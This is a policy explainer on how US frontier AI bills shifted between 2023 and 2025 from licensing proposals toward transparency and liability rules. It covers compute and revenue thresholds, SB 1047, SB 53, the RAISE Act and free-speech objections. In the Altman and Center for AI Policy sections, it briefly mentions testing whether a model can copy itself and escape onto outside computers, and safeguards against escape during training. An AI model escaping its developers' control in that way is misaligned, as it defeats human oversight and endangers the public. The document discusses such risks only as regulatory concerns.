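# How US frontier AI bills moved from licensing toward transparency and liability, 2023–2025

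## What is the difference between pre-approval, transparency and liability rules?

Frontier AI bills are proposed laws for the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, which a small number of companies build at great cost. Their sponsors worry that these models might help someone make a biological weapon, carry out a large cyberattack or escape their developers' control. In 2023, several prominent proposals in Washington would have required developers to get a government licence first. California and New York later passed transparency laws that don't make developers wait for an official to approve a model. California's SB 53, the first law of its kind in the country according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risk and to report serious incidents. New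 York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, has similar requirements.

### Which models the bills cover

"Frontier model" has no settled legal meaning. The Institute for Law & AI's *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* collects competing terms, including "dual-use foundation models" from President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 and "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk" from the European Union's AI Act. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) quotes the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, which defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model that outperforms all models that have been widely deployed for at least 12 months. That definition captures the idea well enough, but it would be hard to use in a statute because a company would have to know, before training starts, how its model will rank at release.

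Legislators therefore look for something they can count, and most have settled on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. According to *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024), one Nvidia A100, a data-centre chip, performs about 1.9×10^20 operations in a week at full speed. At that rate, 10,000 such chips would need about a year to reach the usual statutory threshold of 10^26 operations. Cloud providers can in principle check a developer's compute figure, and models trained with more compute have tended to be more capable. Developers can also estimate compute before training begins, whereas test results are available only after training and user numbers only after release. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which experts wrote at Governor Gavin Newsom's request, points out that it is hard to impose a duty on a developer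 before the developer can know that it is covered.

Compute is only a proxy for danger, and it is becoming a weaker one. Heim and Koessler wanted to use it as a first filter to pick out models that deserve a closer look, but thought it too crude to decide which safeguards a model needs. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, a model that gives better answers when it computes for longer after the user asks a question. A count of training operations leaves out that extra computation. The smaller o1-mini could beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics and almost certainly fell below the 10^26 threshold, according to *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025). *Beyond Training* (2026) suggests that a capability requiring 10^26 training operations in one design may require 10^24, a hundredth as many, in another that uses more computation when answering.

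Training compute has also become harder to count. Heim and Koessler could leave out the adjustments that developers make after the main training run because these usually added about 1 percent, but a year later Ball and Ramakrishnan reported industry estimates of 10 to 20 percent of the total. California and New York include these adjustments in their counts. Regulators mostly rely on the developer's own figure, because none of the regimes reviewed in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) has an independent technical way to check it.

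Another objection to compute thresholds is that computing gets cheaper every year, so a fixed number of operations would eventually cover far more than frontier models. Later versions of SB 1047, California's 2024 bill, addressed this by also requiring that the compute cost more than $100 million.

Revenue tests measure the company instead of the model. SB 53 reserves its heavier duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and New York later adopted the same figure, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* explains. The governor's experts had cautioned against generic tests of company size, citing the Chinese developer DeepSeek as a small entity with an influential model. Ball and Ramakrishnan favour a company-based test, but tied to spending on AI research and development instead (they suggest $1 billion a year,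 for illustration). Revenue is a cruder measure because a start-up with rich investors and few customers could train a very powerful model and stay under the threshold.

### Seven legal instruments

Bills can impose quite different rules on the developer of a model they cover. They differ in who decides, when they decide, what happens if the state does not respond, and what a court can order.

A pre-approval rule bars a developer from training or releasing a model until a public body, or someone it authorises, approves. The familiar form is a **licence**, which an agency can grant, refuse or revoke. If the agency doesn't respond, the developer may not proceed, unless the law sets a deadline after which an unanswered application counts as granted. A court can stop or punish a developer that goes ahead without permission, and it can review a refusal. American law has many such rules. *The California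 Report* cites a Clean Air Act programme that requires a permit for certain kinds of plant if they could emit 100 tons of a regulated pollutant a year. A licence for models above 10^26 operations would have the same structure.

If the law requires a **certificate from an accredited auditor**, a private firm decides whether a model can be released. The June 2024 draft of SB 1047, which California's Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) analysed and printed, would have required one from 2028 before any commercial or public use of a covered model. A new state office, the Frontier Model Division, would have accredited the auditors. Developers would not have needed the state to approve each model, but they could not have released one if the auditor withheld the certificate or the state had accredited no auditors. A court could have fined a developer for skipping the audit,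 but could have halted the model only if there was actual harm or an imminent threat to public safety. The certificate is a form of pre-approval, because somebody with state authority has to agree before the release. The committee's analysis insisted that the bill created no "state-sponsored licensing regime", which is fair if a licence must come from the state.

Under **self-certification**, a named senior officer of the developer signs a statement that the company has met the legal standard and sends it to the state. The same draft of SB 1047 would have required this within 30 days after release and then every year, under penalty of perjury. The state doesn't have to reply for the model to stay on the market. Courts become involved if the statement is missing or false.

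A statute can also forbid dangerous releases and leave the developer to decide whether the prohibition applies, making it **a ban that the developer must apply to itself**. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's Senate passed in June 2025 included such a ban. According to Willkie's *New York State Senate passes RAISE Act* (2025), a large developer could not release a frontier model if doing so carried an "unreasonable" risk of critical harm. (SB 1047 defined critical harm as mass casualties, damage of $500 million or more, or comparable harm of listed kinds.) The developer judges the risk before release, and neither the state nor anyone else has to confirm its judgment. If the attorney general disagrees, a judge reconsiders the question. Under the Senate version, the judge could have imposed penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, and could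 also have issued an injunction, the trade publication PYMNTS reported. A developer may learn what "unreasonable" means only in court.

Transparency rules let a company decide whether to release a model but require it to disclose how it handles the risks. The company can go ahead without a response from the state, because it doesn't need approval. A **frontier AI framework** is a published document in which a developer says how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks. The developer chooses the danger thresholds and safeguards and keeps the document current. Under SB 53, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments by the time it releases each new model. The statute's text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), allows only the attorney general to seek penalties, of up to $1 million per violation, from a large developer that fails to publish required documents, misleads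 the public or breaks its own framework. It provides for injunctions only to protect whistleblowers. Because a company can be penalized for breaking its own framework, it has some reason to write the framework vaguely.

A developer files an **incident report** after something has gone wrong. The developer initially decides whether an event meets the statutory definition. It then has 15 days to notify the state under California's law and 72 hours under the amended New York text published by the New York State Senate. Both laws shorten the deadline to 24 hours when death or serious injury is imminent. The model can stay in use if the state does not act on the report, and a court can fine a large developer that never files one. *The California Report* describes such systems as valuable because they let a government learn of harms that nobody thought to list in advance. It also cites evidence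 of low compliance with mandatory reporting of vaccine reactions, which suggests that a lack of reports does not prove a lack of incidents.

**Liability after harm** needs no regulator. An injured person sues, and a judge or jury decides whether the developer must pay. In an ordinary negligence case, the test is reasonable care, meaning the care a reasonable person would take in the same situation. Courts usually order damages, and the prospect of paying them may change what a developer does long before anyone is hurt. Damages compensate a victim, unlike the fines attached to the other instruments, which punish the breach of a statutory duty whether or not anyone was harmed. The amended RAISE Act gives private parties no right to sue over breaches of the act itself, but it leaves duties under other law in place.

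### Licences and injunctions

Under a licence requirement, a developer needs approval before releasing a model. If the state can only seek an injunction, which is a court order to do something or to stop doing it, the developer can lawfully release the model without approval until a judge forbids it. Because both can keep a model off the market, people sometimes overlook this difference and speak as if a bill with either one lets the government block releases.

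A licensing office with too few engineers builds up a backlog, which delays safe and dangerous models alike. If an attorney general has the same shortage and can only seek injunctions, both kinds are likely to be released. Licensing also puts the burden of proof on the developer, who has to satisfy the agency before release. To get an injunction, the attorney general has to notice the problem, gather evidence and persuade a judge, possibly within days. An injunction cannot always undo a release. If a developer has posted its model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) for anyone to download, a court can order it to delete its own copies but has no practical way to retrieve the rest.

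Asking what happens if the regulator stays silent also helps to classify rules that look like licences. The amended RAISE Act bars large developers from operating a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement on file. This is a transparency rule rather than pre-approval, because a developer that files the statement and pays its share of the office's costs can carry on without waiting for anyone to judge the model.

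Prior restraint is a recurring term in arguments about pre-approval. In US free-speech law, it means a government bar on expression before it occurs, as opposed to punishment afterwards. Either a licensing requirement or an injunction can be a prior restraint, and courts presume such restraints unconstitutional. Critics of the bills apply the term to rules that stop a model's release in advance.

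Permissionless innovation is a policy principle with no legal force of its own. It holds that the law should allow new technology by default and deal with harms after they appear. On this view, the burden of justification falls on whoever wants to restrict a technology, not on its inventor.

### An invented developer

Larkfield is a hypothetical company with annual revenue of $800 million. It has trained a model with 2×10^26 operations, at a compute cost of $150 million. The model exceeds the compute threshold in every state bill and the cost threshold in SB 1047, and the company exceeds the revenue threshold in SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act. All of these bills would cover Larkfield, so any difference in how they treat it comes from the kinds of rules they use.

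Small changes to the numbers would alter that result. At Larkfield's prices, 10^26 operations cost $75 million, so a model just over the compute threshold would fall below the $100 million cost threshold and outside SB 1047. It would also fall outside the June 2025 version of the RAISE Act, which combined the same two figures, according to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. It would still be a frontier model under SB 53. If Larkfield's revenue were $400 million instead, SB 53 would require a basic transparency report at release and reports of any critical incidents, but no framework.

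### Dates of the bills

The dates for the two enacted laws come mainly from AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025), AGORA's entry for SB 53, and the bill tracker LegiPlex (2025). Gounardes (2025), the RAISE Act's Senate sponsor, announced its passage in the Senate. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) gives the date of the amendments.

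- **Federal licensing proposals:** 2023 and 2024
- **California SB 1047:** Assembly privacy committee hearing, 18 June 2024; veto, September 2024
- **California SB 53:** introduction, 7 January 2025; final vote, 13 September 2025; signature, 29 September 2025; effect, 1 January 2026
- **New York RAISE Act:** introduction, 5 March 2025; Senate passage, 12 June 2025; signature, 19 December 2025; signature of amendments, 27 March 2026; effect of the amended act, 1 January 2027

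## What did the licensing proposals of 2023 and 2024 ask for?

Between May 2023 and December 2024, the head of OpenAI, a group of researchers, an advocacy organisation and two groups of senators each proposed some form of government permission for the most capable AI models. They disagreed about when a developer should need it. If developers need permission to train a model, officials can stop a dangerous one before it exists, but they have little evidence of what it will be able to do. If developers need permission only to release a model, officials can look at test results, but by then the developer has already paid to train it and someone could steal the finished model.

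### Altman's licensing agency

Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, testified before a Senate subcommittee on technology and the law on 16 May 2023. In his written testimony, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (Altman, 2023), he suggested "licensing or registration requirements" for developing and releasing models above a capability threshold. The two options differ greatly because only licensing requires developers to wait for approval.

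At the hearing, Senator John Kennedy of Louisiana asked each witness for two or three concrete reforms (Hendrix, 2023, *Transcript*). Altman called for a new agency that would license any effort above a certain scale of capabilities and could revoke the licence. He also wanted safety standards with specific tests that a model must pass before deployment, such as a check on whether it can copy itself and escape onto outside computers. Independent experts would audit the results, so that nobody had to rely on the company or the agency alone. Altman agreed with Senator Lindsey Graham that the threat of losing a licence, and with it the business, would give companies a reason to behave.

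Senator Jon Ossoff asked where the law should set the threshold for requiring a licence. Altman thought a compute threshold would be easiest but preferred a list of capabilities, such as the ability to manipulate people's beliefs or help create new biological agents. Such a list could determine who needs a licence to release a model but not who needs one to train it, because capabilities, unlike compute, are uncertain until the model exists. Altman wanted to exempt start-ups, individual researchers and open-source projects. He also told Senator Mazie Hirono that the models of 2023 did not need a licensing agency, and that he had in mind future models on the way to artificial general intelligence (AI that could match people at most intellectual work).

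Of the other two witnesses, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, proposed a system modelled on the Food and Drug Administration. A developer would have to convince outside scientists that a product's benefits outweighed its harms, and an agency could recall the product later. The other witness, Christina Montgomery of IBM, argued for regulating particular uses of AI through existing agencies. When Graham pressed her on whether developers should need a licence, she conceded that some potentially should.

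### The researchers' case for licences, and their doubts

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., July 2023) set out the reasoning behind licences at length. Its 24 authors included academics and staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, and not all of them endorsed every claim. The paper argued that a government needs a process for writing safety standards, information about what developers are doing, and some way of making developers comply.

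The 2023 paper "Frontier AI Regulation: Managing Emerging Risks to Public Safety" described three ways to secure compliance, each stricter than the one before. Companies could certify themselves voluntarily. A supervisory authority could demand information from companies and, once they had broken the rules, name them publicly, fine them and bar the worst offenders from the market. Or the government could require a licence for wide deployment. A developer would have to show that it met safety standards to get the licence, and a regulator could revoke it if the developer stopped meeting them, as financial regulators in Europe can with banks. The proposed standards included an assessment of the model's dangerous capabilities, scrutiny by outside experts, and release conditions that depend on the risk found.

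The authors thought a second licence, for development, might be needed as well. Thieves can take a model before its release, and companies use models internally or with small groups of testers long before the public sees them. Even limited access can let a model spread. Meta let researchers apply for the weights of its LLaMA model in February 2023, and within a week users had posted them on several websites. Some developers might never sell their models, but use them to make other products for sale. To get a development licence, a company might have to show that it could protect its model from theft and that it had assessed the risks before a new training run. American law already has similar rules for builders of experimental aircraft, who need a special certificate before testing them, and for laboratories that hold certain dangerous pathogens, which must register with the government and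 accept inspections.

The paper supports licensing only hesitantly. It argues that a licence is justified only for the highest-risk activities, where there is evidence of possible large-scale harm and milder rules look inadequate, and it warns that requiring one for the models of 2023 could burden developers out of proportion to the danger. It acknowledges that its definition of frontier AI was too imprecise for a statute and that no comprehensive set of tests for dangerous capabilities existed. A licensing office set up at that point would have had little to measure applicants against. The paper also warns that rules written too early could become difficult to change, that a regulator short of experts could come to depend on the companies it supervised, and that the costs could entrench large firms and slow down safety research.

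The paper suggested that governments could immediately encourage standards and consider getting more information from developers through disclosure duties, monitoring and whistleblower protection. California's SB 53 has much in common with these suggestions. A legislator could therefore have taken the paper as a reason to start with transparency and leave licences for later.

### The Blumenthal–Hawley framework

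In September 2023, Richard Blumenthal, the Connecticut Democrat who had chaired the May hearing, and Josh Hawley of Missouri, the subcommittee's senior Republican, published a framework for legislation. The text from Blumenthal's office would require companies to register with an independent oversight body if they developed sophisticated general-purpose models, such as OpenAI's GPT-4, or models for high-risk situations, such as facial recognition. The second category is unrelated to frontier models as later bills define them, since a facial recognition system can be small and cheap.

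To hold a licence, a developer would have to maintain programmes for risk management, pre-deployment testing, data governance and the reporting of adverse incidents. The oversight body could audit companies that applied, and might share enforcement with state attorneys general. Its staff would have to follow strict conflict-of-interest rules meant to keep them from serving the industry.

The senators also wanted people harmed by an AI system to be able to sue the company, and they wanted Congress to make clear that Section 230 does not apply to AI. That section of the Communications Decency Act protects online services from most lawsuits over what their users post. The framework also included a public database of models and incidents, so it combined licensing, transparency and liability, which later debates often treated as alternatives.

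The senators had left much of the procedure open, as the example of Larkfield, the invented developer, shows. Its model is general-purpose and more capable than GPT-4, so Larkfield clearly has to register. It submits information about the model and evidence of its four programmes, and the oversight body sends auditors.

Suppose Larkfield's own tests show that the model gives useful help to someone trying to make a pathogen more infectious. Larkfield has the testing programme that the framework requires for a licence, but the framework does not state which test result would lead to a refusal. Altman's plan was stricter on this point because it included tests that the model itself had to pass.

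Larkfield also can't tell whether it should have applied before it spent $150 million on training. The duty to register falls on companies "developing" models, which suggests applying early, but testing is only required before deployment, which suggests applying later. Because the body audits "companies seeking licenses", the licence seems to belong to the company, and it's unclear whether Larkfield's next model would need a new one. The framework sets no deadline for a decision, so Larkfield would have to wait as long as the auditors took. After release, it would have to report adverse incidents, and an injured person could sue it even though it held a licence. The framework has no rule on how the body would withdraw that licence.

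Gaps like these are normal in an outline, and the senators intended to fill them in a bill. The Center for AI Policy's *Strengths of Hawley and Blumenthal's Framework* praised the plan but noted that legislation would need specific criteria for which systems require a licence.

### Reports without permission

The threshold of 10^26 training operations that later bills used came from Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023. The order used the Defense Production Act, a Cold War statute, to direct the Commerce Department to make companies report on models trained above that threshold, or above 10^23 operations if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Companies had to tell the government about their training runs, how they protected the model's weights, and how the model performed in red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do harm.

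Under the order, Larkfield would have reported its plans and test results, but it could have released the model without anyone's approval, however alarming the results were. The order was a transparency measure by the distinctions that separate the later bills, though the information went to the government rather than the public.

The executive order was also the only one of these federal measures to take effect, but a later president could revoke it. In October 2024, while the Commerce Department was working on detailed reporting rules, the Center for AI Policy urged Congress on its *Model Legislation* (2024) page to authorise the reports explicitly. Congress did not, and President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

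### Four permits for one model

The most detailed licensing plan was the Center for AI Policy's own. The group, a Washington organisation concerned with catastrophic risks from AI, published the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act on 9 April 2024 as model legislation, a draft that congressional offices could adopt in whole or in part. The blogger thezvi, in *RTFB*, went through it section by section. A new federal agency would have sorted AI systems into four tiers:

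- **Low concern:** at first, any system trained with less than 10^24 operations. The developer has no duties.
- **Medium concern:** systems above that figure with a small chance of acquiring a dangerous capability. The developer registers its training plan in advance and tests the system every month. If it scores 80 percent on any of certain benchmarks, the developer stops training and reports.
- **High concern:** systems with a capability that could pose major security risks, or at or very near the frontier. The developer needs permits.
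- **Extremely high concern:** a category that the agency would have a year to define, with deployment rules due within 30 months.

At Larkfield's prices, 10^24 operations cost $750,000, so the bill would have required companies far smaller than those California and New York now regulate to register and test. The threshold seemed too low to thezvi, who supported much of the bill.

A high-concern system would need separate permits for the hardware, training, possession of the weights and deployment. A training permit would cover one system with the features listed in the application, and a deployment permit would cover one final version for a specific set of users. A developer that substantially changed either would have to apply again. Developers of specialised tools, such as those for weather forecasting and fraud detection, could use a form of less than two pages.

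An applicant for a training permit had to describe the most capable system it intended to build, explain why building it would be safe and predict how its capabilities would develop. It also needed a plan to stop if the results differed from that prediction, and safeguards against the model escaping during training. To deploy a model, a developer had to present evidence that it would reliably behave as intended, and a plan to monitor it and shut it down if necessary. Three randomly chosen officials, whom the bill called AI judges, would score the application within 60 days. They could approve it, refuse it, attach conditions or request changes. The developer could appeal to a board and then to the courts.

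The bill let the agency set the passing score, and an applicant's resources and reputation would count toward its score. This troubled thezvi because officials could reject a company that met every technical requirement but that they distrusted or disliked. By thezvi's count, a model whose weights anyone can download would fail five of the eight deployment criteria, since its developer can neither trace its users nor prevent them from removing its safeguards. Jason Green-Lowe, the group's executive director, replied to a different critic that open-source projects would pay no application fees and that regulators would have to treat them fairly. That may be true, but a fee exemption doesn't help a model meet criteria that open release makes almost impossible to meet.

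In an emergency, the President could suspend permits, seize weights or halt frontier development for up to a year, and longer with the consent of Congress. Green-Lowe stressed that the emergency powers would lapse after two months without presidential approval. Training a model after being refused a permit would be a felony, which thezvi says carried 10 to 25 years in prison. Using or improving a frontier model without a permit would be only a misdemeanour, which gave a company that expected a refusal some reason not to apply. The bill would also in many cases make developers liable for harm without proof of negligence, and would allow the agency to require insurance.

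### From the Romney framework to a power of veto

One week later, on 16 April 2024, Senator Mitt Romney of Utah and three colleagues from both sides of the Senate proposed a much narrower framework (AGORA, *Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks*, 2024). It would cover only models trained with more than 10^26 operations that were either general-purpose or intended for bioengineering, chemical engineering, cybersecurity or nuclear development. Officials would consider only biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear threats.

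Under the senators' proposal, a developer would have to notify the oversight body and build in safeguards before training a model, but it would not need permission to train. Before release, it would have to undergo an evaluation and obtain a licence specifying how widely it could share the model. A low-risk model might qualify for open release, while a riskier one might be limited to vetted customers. Companies that sold or rented very large amounts of computing power would have to check their customers and report large purchases, which would help the government detect developers that had failed to notify it.

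The senators hadn't decided who should run the system. The options were the Commerce Department, the Energy Department, a new agency, or an interagency committee like the one that reviews foreign investment. *Romney, Reed, Moran, King Unveil Framework to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, from Senator Reed's office, quotes Romney's hope that the framework would be a "starting point for discussion". The senators invited comments until 17 May.

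The bill that followed on 19 December 2024, the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (AGORA, 2024), dropped the licence. It would have created an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department to set standards for testing and reducing risks during development. Developers would need no permission to train a model and would no longer have to give notice beforehand. Before deploying a model, a developer would have to run an evaluation designed by the office and submit the results with a written notice. The evaluation would compare what a person could do towards building such a weapon or mounting a cyberattack with and without the model's help.

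The office could then open a review, which it had to complete within 90 days of accepting the notice. If it found that the developer had not reduced the risks enough, it could prohibit deployment, with an explanation. The developer could improve the model and ask for another review, or appeal to the Secretary of Commerce. Anyone who knowingly deployed a prohibited model faced up to ten years in prison, and fines for breaches of the act could reach $1 million a day.

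If the office did not respond to a notice, Larkfield could have released its model, whereas an unanswered licence application would have blocked the release. Under the bill, the office "may" open a review, and the only models banned from deployment were those it had already prohibited. Larkfield could arguably have released its model even during a review, unless the Commerce Secretary used a separate power to set timelines by regulation. The government thus had a veto over releases, a weaker power than pre-approval, although a developer facing a possible ban would probably have waited for the review to end. The veto did not cover purely internal use, because "deploy" meant giving access to someone outside the company. Anderljung and colleagues had considered a development licence for internal use, among other situations.

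### How far the proposals got

| Proposal | Permission to train? | Permission to release? | Furthest stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman, May 2023 | Yes | Yes | Testimony at a hearing |
| Anderljung and colleagues, July 2023 | Possibly | Yes, for the highest risks | Research paper |
| Blumenthal–Hawley framework, September 2023 | Unclear | Implied | Outline for a bill |
| Executive Order 14110, October 2023 | No, report only | No, report only | In force until January 2025 |
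| Center for AI Policy bill, April 2024 | Yes | Yes | Model legislation |
| Romney framework, April 2024 | No, notice only | Yes | Led to a bill |
| Romney bill, December 2024 | No | No, but a possible veto | Introduced in the Senate |

Critics attacked licensing as a prior restraint and a threat to innovation, but neither chamber of Congress voted on any of these proposals.

The Blumenthal–Hawley framework came out shortly before a Senate Judiciary hearing on AI, according to Akin Gump's *Sens. Richard Bluementhal (D-CT) and Josh Hawley (R-MO) Unveil Bipartisan AI Framework* (2023). Georgetown University's CSET, a research centre on security and technology, noted press reports that a bill would follow. The two senators later proposed a bill that required federal clearance for advanced models, according to Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going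 to market* (2025).

By May 2025, licensing had lost its best-known supporter in the industry. Altman testified to the Senate again that month and urged Congress to keep doing what had worked for American innovation and avoid a silly mistake, a message Fortune (2025) described as "worlds away" from his 2023 testimony. His change of position came too late to explain why the earlier plans stalled, though it would have made a new plan harder to pass.

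Timing is enough to explain why the Romney bill did not pass. It was introduced fifteen days before that Congress ended on 3 January 2025, and the holidays fell in between. A bill that has not passed when a Congress ends must be reintroduced in the next one. Romney, who had not run for re-election, left the Senate the day the Congress ended.

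## What were the prior-restraint and innovation objections?

Opponents responded to the 2023 licensing proposals almost immediately. Americans for Prosperity's *Congress should not create Sam Altman's regulatory moat for AI* appeared in the week of Altman's testimony, and two longer essays against licensing were online by mid-July. The critics agreed on opposing licensing more than on their reasons. Some wanted the law to deal with harm after it happened, a view that naturally favours liability. Others worried about free speech or open software, which a large damages award can threaten as much as a refused licence can.

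### Default permission

In March 2024, Thierer, a senior fellow at the free-market R Street Institute, asked a House subcommittee for a national AI policy that builds on the "winning bipartisan vision" Congress had for the internet in the 1990s (Thierer 2024). In other House testimony, he called the 1990s internet policy one of the "public policy success stories of our lifetimes" and argued that Europe had decimated its technology sector by over-regulating it.

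The early internet illustrates the reasoning behind permissionless innovation. In 1996, people could open an online shop or a search engine without persuading an official that it was a good idea. Many tried, most failed, and hardly anyone could have predicted which would succeed. A licensing office would have had to make that prediction. It would also have had a reason to be too strict, because officials get blamed for harmful products they approve, while few people notice a useful product that never reached the market. Americans for Prosperity also argued that licences would help China catch up.

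The internet is weaker evidence for this than it seems. In 1996 Congress also passed Section 230, which protected the young online services from liability for most of what their users posted. Because they had this protection as well as freedom from licensing, their success can't show how an industry does when it needs no permission but is liable for the harm it causes. The comparison with Europe is also loose, because European start-ups had less venture capital and a market divided by language.

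Supporters of licensing point to other industries. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, take aircraft, drugs and nuclear reactors as their models. They note that the Federal Aviation Administration was a response to the 1956 collision of two airliners over the Grand Canyon, and they argue that after an accident with a sufficiently dangerous AI, it may be too late to legislate. The law firm Paul, Weiss (2026) makes the narrower point that action after a model's release won't always succeed, particularly if the model is open source.

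The strength of this reply depends on the harm. If a chatbot gives bad tax advice, the customer can sue and the company can correct the fault. Lawsuits and later fixes can't undo an epidemic, and Anderljung and colleagues had argued for licences only for the highest-risk activities. The internet of the 1990s doesn't show whether correcting faults afterwards would work for a technology whose first serious failure might kill thousands of people.

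The objection applies directly to licences and compulsory auditor's certificates. It applies less to a ban that developers apply themselves, though they must still justify a release before any harm has appeared. Publishing a framework takes staff time but doesn't delay a release. The principle supports using liability instead.

### Free speech

A licence is a prior restraint only if it restrains speech, so critics first have to show that an AI model, or what it produces, counts as speech. *Why the First Amendment Protects Artificial Intelligence* (Barthold, 2026) relies on Americans' right to receive information from any source and on companies' right to editorial control, which the Supreme Court confirmed in *Moody v. NetChoice*, a case about social media platforms. Barthold argues that developers exercise that control when they select training data, set a model's objectives and shape its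 guardrails. On that view, an agency that withheld a licence until a model refused certain questions would be editing a publication before anyone could read it.

The lack of a human author may not matter much to whether the First Amendment protects AI-generated text. Mark and Scher cite the legal scholar Eugene Volokh, who notes that the amendment covers even the speech of foreign propagandists and the dead, because their audience benefits. They want the government to restrict dangerous models. They agree with critics of licensing that the Constitution probably protects text that people produce with such a model, but disagree with them about the model itself.

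#### The code cases

Lawyers who argue that an AI model is speech usually start with *Bernstein v. Department of Justice*. A professor wanted to publish the code for an encryption algorithm, and federal export rules required him to get a licence first. In 1999 a divided panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, sided with him. It held that encryption source code, as cryptographers used it, was expressive because they wrote it to state hypotheses precisely and to let colleagues check their work. The court then agreed to rehear the case and withdrew the opinion, but the case became moot before the rehearing, so the opinion is not binding on any court.

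Two other appeals courts soon took up the question. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit compared source code to a musical score, which most people can't read but musicians use to communicate, and held that the First Amendment protects it. The court sent the case back for a judge to review the export rules under intermediate scrutiny, which a law passes if it serves an important purpose unrelated to suppressing ideas and burdens little more speech than necessary. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit applied the same test to a man who had posted a program for unlocking DVDs. He lost because the law targeted the program's ability to unlock discs, not the information it conveyed to readers.

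The most recent of these rulings came on 12 February 2026, in a case about files for 3D-printing guns. New Jersey prohibits people from distributing such files to residents who aren't registered or licensed gun manufacturers, and a company called Defense Distributed argued that all computer code is speech. The Third Circuit disagreed, holding that the First Amendment can cover code only if the person claiming protection shows that the particular use communicates ideas. Judges must look at what kind of code it is, who is communicating with whom and for what purpose. The court observed that robbing a bank might teach others how to do it, but nobody has a First Amendment right to rob one. Defense Distributed lost because its complaint explained too little about its files, so the court never decided whether they were speech.

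None of these four cases involved an AI model. The law may also shift again soon, because Defense Distributed (2026) has asked the Supreme Court whether the First Amendment covers "communicative computer code without more". New Jersey filed its opposition on 25 November 2026, according to the docket for *Defense Distributed, et al., Petitioners v. Jennifer Davenport* (2026). The justices have not yet announced whether they will hear the case.

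#### Weights as speech

Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably covers a developer's training program, because it is text that engineers write and discuss, but probably doesn't cover the weights, because nobody exchanges ideas by reading billions of numbers. They liken weights to object code, the machine-readable form of a program, and state that the Ninth Circuit denied object code protection in *Bernstein*. But the *Bernstein* majority expressed no opinion on object code, as the Third Circuit points out, and in *Corley* the Second Circuit presumed that even object code is covered when one programmer uses it to communicate with another.

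A better answer for regulators is that they're regulating conduct. A rule against releasing a model that can help build a weapon concerns what the model can do, just as the DVD law concerned what the program could do. This argument works well for a model that might carry out a cyberattack by itself, but less well for one that explains how to grow a pathogen, because there the danger is in the words. A DVD program unlocks discs, whereas a language model's main function is to produce language. Dean Ball, who opposes the "code is speech" shortcut and whom Zvi quotes in *The Once And Future Fable #5*, wants lawyers to build their cases on that difference.

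A licensing requirement could survive a prior-restraint challenge even if courts treat models as speech. Mark and Scher distinguish a classic prior restraint, such as an order not to publish a research paper, from an administrative one, in which an agency reviews applications under set procedures. They expect courts to permit the administrative kind, whereas the government can justify a classic restraint only by showing a direct, immediate and irreparable threat. Courts have generally been more willing to accept permit schemes if officials must decide promptly and a judge can review a refusal. On those grounds, the Center for AI Policy's bill, which included a 60-day deadline and appeals, would stand a better chance than the Blumenthal–Hawley framework, which set no deadline.

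#### Disclosure and damages

The First Amendment also limits the government's power to make people speak, so it can be raised against transparency laws, which critics often recommend as the gentler alternative. California's AB 2013 requires developers to publish a summary of the data they used to train generative AI. xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, sued, claiming mainly that the law takes its trade secrets and compels speech (Sokhansanj, *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, 2026). On 4 March 2026, the district court refused to suspend the law (Chambers, *Trade Secrets 2026*, 2026), but Lawfare reports that the judge thought xAI had "a distinct possibility of prevailing on the merits" later. xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, where the Knight Institute filed a brief, *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), defending such laws as a way to break the companies' monopoly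 on information about their own systems.

A requirement to disclose a frontier AI framework could be more vulnerable in court than a requirement to disclose a list of datasets. Coleman (2026), in slides for Kentucky legislators, warned that courts often strike down laws compelling subjective or overly burdensome disclosures, and a company's view of its own catastrophic risks is more subjective than a description of its data. A ban that developers apply to themselves raises the older problem of prior restraint if a judge enforces it by injunction.

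Liability avoids the special presumption against prior restraints, but the First Amendment still applies. Damages for libel have constitutional limits, and damages for what a chatbot writes could have similar ones. The Third Circuit said that manufacturers have no absolute protection when a product runs on defective code and causes damage. A model that crashes a power grid seems to fit that description, but one that gives harmful advice is arguably more like a book.

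Coleman would rather rely on existing law, such as defamation, fraud and consumer protection. FIRE, a free-speech organisation, agrees and warns against laws that lead developers to suppress lawful answers to avoid legal trouble. Fear of damages can have the same effect, so anyone who opposes licensing for this reason should also be wary of broad liability.

### Capture

Altman's request for a licensing agency made many people suspicious because OpenAI would have been among the first companies to get a licence. Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer but it contains the answers* reports that Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, soon echoed him, and calls a licence inherently anti-competitive. A large company can spread the cost of lawyers and safety tests over many customers, while a challenger pays much the same before it has any customers and then waits for a decision as the established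 companies keep selling.

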